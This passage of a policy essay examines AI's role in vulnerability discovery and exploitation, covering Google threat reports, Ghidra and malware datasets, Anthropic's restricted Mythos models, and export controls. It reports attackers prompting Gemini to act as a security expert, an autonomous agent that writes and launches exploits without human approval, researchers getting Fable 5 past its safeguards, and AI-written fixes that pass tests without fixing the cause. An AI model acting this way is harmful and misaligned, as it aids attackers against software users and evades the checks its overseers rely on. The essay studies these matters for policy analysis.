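In the first, criminals planned a mass attack using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's developers don't know about. It let them bypass the second login step in a widely used open-source administration tool, provided they already had a valid password. Google was highly confident that the criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, partly because their code was full of textbook-style explanations and contained an invented severity score. Google alerted the developers and may have stopped the attack. Since the flaw was new and the program was open source, a search for known functions in machine code would not have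 found it.

In another case, a group that Google calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert and asked for help finding flaws in router firmware. The search tools in the BinAres study also mainly target firmware, but UNC2814 was questioning a chatbot rather than matching functions. The third case is closest to Anthropic's experiment, with the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploit code. Google judged that the group could hardly have built such a large stock of exploits without AI.

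The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that some attackers had moved from writing prompts to running systems of several AI agents. The main example is exploit_agent, which Google found on an attacker's server that had been left open to the internet. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that exploit_agent compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch announcement, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it, all without needing human approval. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) notes that two months earlier, Google had reported that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous system used against real targets.

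Attackers used Exploit_agent to compare patched and unpatched software in the wild, but probably as source code. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) describes an excerpt from the system's output in which it examines a plugin for WordPress, the website-building program. Developers distribute WordPress plugins as readable source code, so comparing two versions requires neither a disassembler nor function matching. Exploit_agent is strong evidence that attackers gain from studying security updates, but it provides almost no evidence about whether similarity models help them.

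It is also unclear how much damage the system did. The server held data stolen from victims, many of them apparently French websites, but it also held scripts for guessing passwords, which could account for some of the thefts. A comment in a configuration file called the system a "pilot". The attribution to Russian speakers rests on comments written in Russian (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google named no group or country, which was sensible given how easily the people behind Olympic Destroyer planted false clues.

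Riley gives another example of how little time defenders may have. Attackers were using two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, before the flaws became public in late August. Security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the disclosure. Another campaign began four days after the disclosure and reached hundreds of organisations. The security company GreyNoise believes the attackers behind it also used language models to write their exploits.

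Many AI-written exploits don't work. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most were useless and probably AI-generated. They still take up defenders' time, because someone has to check which ones work. Google found that current attack systems "trade stealth for velocity" and leave many traces that defenders can detect, though it expects this to change as the models improve.

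Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, according to Markovic's account of that analysis. Attackers used 22 zero-days in August, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. The rise in zero-days is not evidence about function search, because somebody had to discover those flaws first.

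### Learned embeddings

Neither Google nor the reporters described attackers using learned embeddings to search compiled code in any of these cases. The attackers used general-purpose language models, often on source code or on public descriptions of flaws.

This is only weak evidence that attackers don't use embedding search, because such a search would be hard to detect. Google learns about attackers from their requests to Gemini, from break-ins at victims' organisations and from servers attackers forget to protect. An attacker who downloads a manufacturer's public firmware and searches it on their own computer with a free model sends nothing to Gemini and touches no victim's network. The break-in might come months later and would look the same however the attacker had chosen the target.

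Attackers also have simpler ways to find copies. They can often identify an outdated library by its version number, as Zhao and colleagues did. If they can't read the version, they can pick another product or try the exploit on many devices. Embedding search should help most against a particular, well-defended target whose software doesn't reveal version numbers. Some attackers, especially those working for governments, pursue such targets, but criminals who want as many victims as possible do not.

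Reading search results also takes everyone less effort now, because a general-purpose language model can do much of it, as in PatchAlign. If attackers now search firmware with less effort, better language models may be as much the reason as better embeddings.

### Can defenders gain as much?

One reply to the dual-use worry is that similarity search finds copies of known flaws and hardly any new ones, since only one of the 500 lookalike functions that Shi and colleagues checked had a similar flaw. Known flaws usually have fixes, so a search mostly leads attackers to problems that defenders could have solved. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 90 zero-days in 2025, and similarity search would have been little help in finding them.

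This limits the danger for software that receives updates. It helps less with a router whose maker has stopped releasing updates, because the flaw is public and the owner can't install a fix. Xiao and colleagues expect slow or difficult patching to become more dangerous as exploits get cheaper, and mention industrial control systems, medical equipment and internet-connected devices.

Defenders can also run the search first. A manufacturer often learns of a flaw before the public does, and it can check its own products without analyzing machine code, because it has the source and should have records of which libraries it used. But Chen and colleagues found that manufacturers usually left outdated libraries in place, even though the version number was often enough to identify them. Finding the flaw was therefore seldom the main obstacle.

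Function search is more useful to people without the source code, such as a hospital that wants to know what software its equipment contains, or a company checking a supplier. They can disconnect a vulnerable device, restrict its network access or demand an update, but they usually can't repair it themselves.

An attacker needs to find only one vulnerable copy in a product that people use, while a defender needs to find them all. Of the copies that Shi and colleagues sampled, 56% contained the flaw, so five confirmed copies would include at least one vulnerable copy about 98% of the time, if each were an independent draw. The best pair of tools in the BinAres study found only about 60% of the known copies in its top 25 results. At a given accuracy, the same model is therefore more useful to an attacker, but each improvement in recall helps the defender more, because the attacker already has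 enough copies to work with.

The same asymmetry applies to writing fixes, because an exploit needs only one route to the flaw, while a fix has to close every route without breaking the program. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write fixes for six serious flaws under various conditions. Both models had low success rates. Their fixes often closed only some of the routes, added checks that passed the tests without fixing the cause, or changed how the program behaved. The results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the flaws and models differed, but they give little reason to expect AI to speed up repairs as much as it has sped up attacks.

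Defenders therefore plausibly gain less than attackers, but mostly for reasons unrelated to function search. Language models save attackers time by writing exploits, while fixes take defenders a long time to write, test and install. Withholding a better embedding model would change neither of these, and it would take a tool away from device owners, who have few other ways to check what a manufacturer has shipped.

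Shortening the patch gap would help regardless of which tools attackers use. Mozilla now releases its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, and Microsoft can install some urgent fixes without restarting the computer. Xiao and colleagues argue that reducing the number of flaws would be a more lasting remedy, for example by rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors. But that requires new software, so it doesn't protect routers already in use that no longer receive updates.

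## Open tools and restricted models: Ghidra, malware datasets and Claude Mythos

Anyone who builds a tool for analysing compiled code has to decide who may use it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gave its tools away. Researchers who collect malware usually publish it in a form that won't run, or keep it to themselves. Anthropic gives only vetted organisations access to its strongest model for security work, and blocks some security work for everyone else.

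### Free tools from an intelligence agency

The NSA built Ghidra for its own analysts and released it free at a security conference in March 2019. In its announcement, the NSA (2019) said it released the program because it expected Ghidra to make defenders more efficient, help newcomers to the profession catch up and improve teaching, and because it wanted to hire people who already knew the tool. Brian Knighton, one of the developers, gave similar reasons in the NSA's *Cybersecurity Speaker Series* (2022) and pointed out that any high-school student could now download it. Rival programs cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to license, according to Axios (*NSA releases cybersecurity tool to the public*, 2019).

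The NSA's announcement did not mention attackers, but Ghidra helps criminals as well as students read machine code. The agency knew the tool could help find flaws. In 2019 Knighton told the Black Hat security conference that the current work used Ghidra for vulnerability research on connected devices, from phones to cars.

Ghidra's release probably changed less for attackers than for students, because government hacking units and successful criminal gangs could already afford a commercial disassembler. Much of the research on function search, including HermesSim, also depends on Ghidra. The tool is just as useful to attackers. Xiao and colleagues gave its decompiled code to the models that wrote the Windows exploits.

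The NSA added a function search called BSim to Ghidra in version 11, which Quarkslab's *How it works* dates to December 2023. BSim takes the decompiler's simplified version of a function and records small pieces of its data flow and control flow as a vector. It is designed to ignore constants, register names and data types, so it would not detect a change in the limit in Flake's function from 100 to 200. The release notes in the NSA's *Ghidra* describe matching across compilers and processors, on an ordinary computer without a server. BSim scored well below the best learned model in REFuSe-Bench, but it comes with a program that analysts already use.

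Academic teams mostly publish their models as well. REFuSe is available under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it, and other researchers have been able to run jTrans and CLAP as their developers released them. The main argument for publishing models is that outsiders can't check claims about software they don't have. For example, BinaryAI's own developers ran it in the 2022 comparison, so everyone else had to take its high scores on trust.

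### Malware that cannot run

A malware collection carries an extra risk because someone could run the files. The 14 organisations whose reports went into MOTIF published only file hashes, which identify a file without containing it, to avoid spreading live malware. Joyce and colleagues could therefore include only samples they already had or could get elsewhere. They disarmed the files before publishing them by overwriting two fields in each header so that Windows will not start the program. This leaves the functions intact, so a similarity model can still learn from them.

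The method came from SOREL-20M, a collection that the security company Sophos (2020) released with ReversingLabs. It contains 10 million disarmed malware samples, but only measurements and metadata for 10 million harmless programs, probably because those programs are under copyright. EMBER, an earlier collection covering about a million files, included only measurements its developers had chosen, and a function model can't train on those.

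Sophos conceded that a skilled attacker might learn techniques from the samples or reassemble some of them, but argued that this would take knowledge and time, and that attackers had easier sources. The samples were also old, and Sophos expected that the servers the malware reported to were gone and that antivirus products would recognise nearly all of the files. These are good arguments about these particular files, but Sophos estimated the effort before AI agents could do much reverse engineering.

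Sophos also made the broader claim that the industry agrees publishing attack tools responsibly makes everyone safer. One of its examples was Mimikatz, which may have taught defenders a lot but also supplied code for Olympic Destroyer.

According to Sophos, people keep malware private mainly to protect intellectual property and to avoid giving malicious software to strangers. Joyce and colleagues list three notable private collections, the largest with 1.3 million samples that Microsoft supplied to one research team. Contracts can also prevent sharing, as when VirusTotal's terms barred the MOTIF team from releasing the antivirus results behind its accuracy figures, although other researchers can request the same results from VirusTotal. When classifiers are tested on different private collections, their results can't be compared.

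### Mythos and the vetted defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and refused to release it to the public until it had safeguards against misuse. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that it had the skills of an advanced security researcher. About 50 organisations received access through Project Glasswing so they could fix widely used software first.

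By June those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many rivals would have similar models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards, so it intended the restriction to give defenders a head start.

The public got a version sooner than that. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June, less than three months after the restriction. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In Anthropic's recent general models, a small detector monitors the model's internal activity on every request and sends suspicious requests to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block them. Anthropic sets the threshold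 so that these safeguards also block many harmless requests. When they block a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and CyberScoop pointed out that Opus 4.8 also has considerable security skills.

Security professionals can apply for looser limits. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, sets out three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access (a red team simulates attacks on an organisation) and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for the first. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each new applicant for the third. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about places where someone could force a member to hand over access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the current model, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by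 default to look for misuse.

In August, Anthropic also made Mythos 5 available through a code scanner. Customers receive a list of flaws in code they own, with suggested fixes, but can't give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model.

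OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives vetted researchers and organisations a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, which they can use to hunt for bugs, study malware and reverse engineer attacks. The objection to both schemes, summed up in the title of Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), is that two companies decide who gets the best defensive tools. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place.

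### The US government's part

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Ten days later the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

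The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks ordinary programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

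OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", covers both episodes. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

### Source code allowed, machine code blocked

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, may look for flaws in source code for any user, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled binaries. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) that source code is mostly in the hands of the people who maintain it, while looking for flaws in binaries is "more commonly an offensive technique", though it acknowledges that some people do so for innocent reasons. Anthropic later allowed source-code searches in Fable 5.1 too.

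The rule suits a software company, which has its own source code, much better than a hospital, which has only the machine code inside its equipment. A hospital can apply for verification, but approval covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A firm whose staff examine a customer's devices needs separate approval. In October Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products that customers would operate themselves.

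Malware analysts have a similar problem. In July Anthropic listed malware reverse engineering as a benign use, which its filters are not meant to stop. By October it was warning that those filters might interrupt malware analysis. The two statements can both be true if the filters make mistakes, but the interruption still delays an analyst in the middle of an incident. Anthropic puts exploit writing on a stricter list, partly because attackers can use patch diffing to build exploits from a published fix.

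SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's safeguards to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic could relax them partly because Opus 5 is worse at taking full control of a program. In a test on open-source projects, Opus 5 did so on 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5, although the two models had at least partial success on nearly the same share of targets (79.4% and 80%).

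### Limits on a model that fits on a laptop

None of these limits applies to the function search itself. HermesSim's learned parameters take up about 1.5 megabytes at four bytes each. The model runs on the user's own computer, so no company can see or screen the queries. If its developers withdrew it, existing copies would keep working.

A withdrawn model would also be easy to replace. The training material is open-source code that anyone can compile, and training took hours for Gemini and days for REFuSe. A ban would therefore mainly stop law-abiding users, such as a hospital's security staff, from using these models.

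Restrictions on large language models can have more effect because companies run the models on their own servers. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its users at once and had a new filter ready within three weeks. The restriction on Mythos also targets the writing of complete exploits, the step at which Mythos Preview outdid the public models in the Windows experiment.

That advantage does not last long. On CyScenarioBench, which measures multi-stage attacks on simulated networks, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, above the 61.7% of the restricted Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 has since reached 76.3%. But people outside the programme can use Opus 5.5, so only filters now keep them from the abilities that Anthropic restricted in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to attempts to get round such filters. Filters do not help when people can download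 a capable model and run it themselves, and Moonshot has published earlier versions of its Kimi model for download.

### Export controls

International rules on hacking tools come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added controls connected with "intrusion software", which is designed to evade a computer's monitoring or defeat its protections in order to take data or make the computer run outside instructions. The controls cover systems specially designed to create, deliver or control such software, and the technology for developing it. They were mainly meant to keep surveillance products away from repressive governments.

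Security researchers objected that the wording also covered their work. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, companies complained that they might need a licence to send details of a flaw to a colleague abroad. Wassenaar's members responded in 2017 by exempting technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or handle security incidents.

A similarity model would fall outside these controls even without the exemptions, because it compares functions and does not evade or defeat anything. The definition of intrusion software expressly excludes reverse-engineering tools, and the arrangement generally doesn't control software that anyone may obtain and pass on. The controls also fit a general-purpose language model poorly, since nobody specially designed it to produce intrusion software. Still, the controls of June 2026 show that a government can restrict a particular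 model, at least when a company in its own country runs it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates products and has little effect on analysis tools. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The duty also covers products already on sale.

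A match from a function search doesn't trigger the reporting rule. If a researcher finds an old OpenSSL function in a router, the manufacturer doesn't have to report it until there is reliable evidence of an attack. Anyone who sells a similarity tool in the EU will have to make it secure like any other product, but the Act doesn't limit what customers search for. A model that researchers publish outside any commercial activity is exempt.

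Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and keep a list of the components in their software. With this list, a manufacturer could find most outdated libraries without searching machine code. It does not have to publish the list, however, so a device's owner may still need a function search. Medical devices have their own legislation and are outside the Act, so the Act will do little for the hospital's most sensitive equipment. The reporting duty covers a router that went on sale in 2022, but the duty to supply fixes generally does not.

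### Faster updates

Xiao and colleagues want software makers to respond to cheap exploits by shortening the patch gap. Mozilla, for example, moved from monthly to weekly small updates. If fixes are finished at random times and go into the next update, this cuts the average wait from about 15 days to three and a half. A strong model can write an exploit faster than that, so some exposure remains, but attackers have far fewer days to use it.

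Anthropic sees checking, disclosing and fixing flaws as the main bottleneck, now that its models find so many. In August it promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. This helps fix the original code, but a router that uses OpenSSL doesn't benefit from a repair until the manufacturer builds it into new firmware, which often takes years.

Weekly updates are also impractical for much of the equipment most at risk. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial and medical systems that their owners can stop only during fixed maintenance windows, or whose firmware only the vendor can change. An operator who installs updates twice a year would wait three months on average to install a fix, even if every fix were ready the day it was needed.
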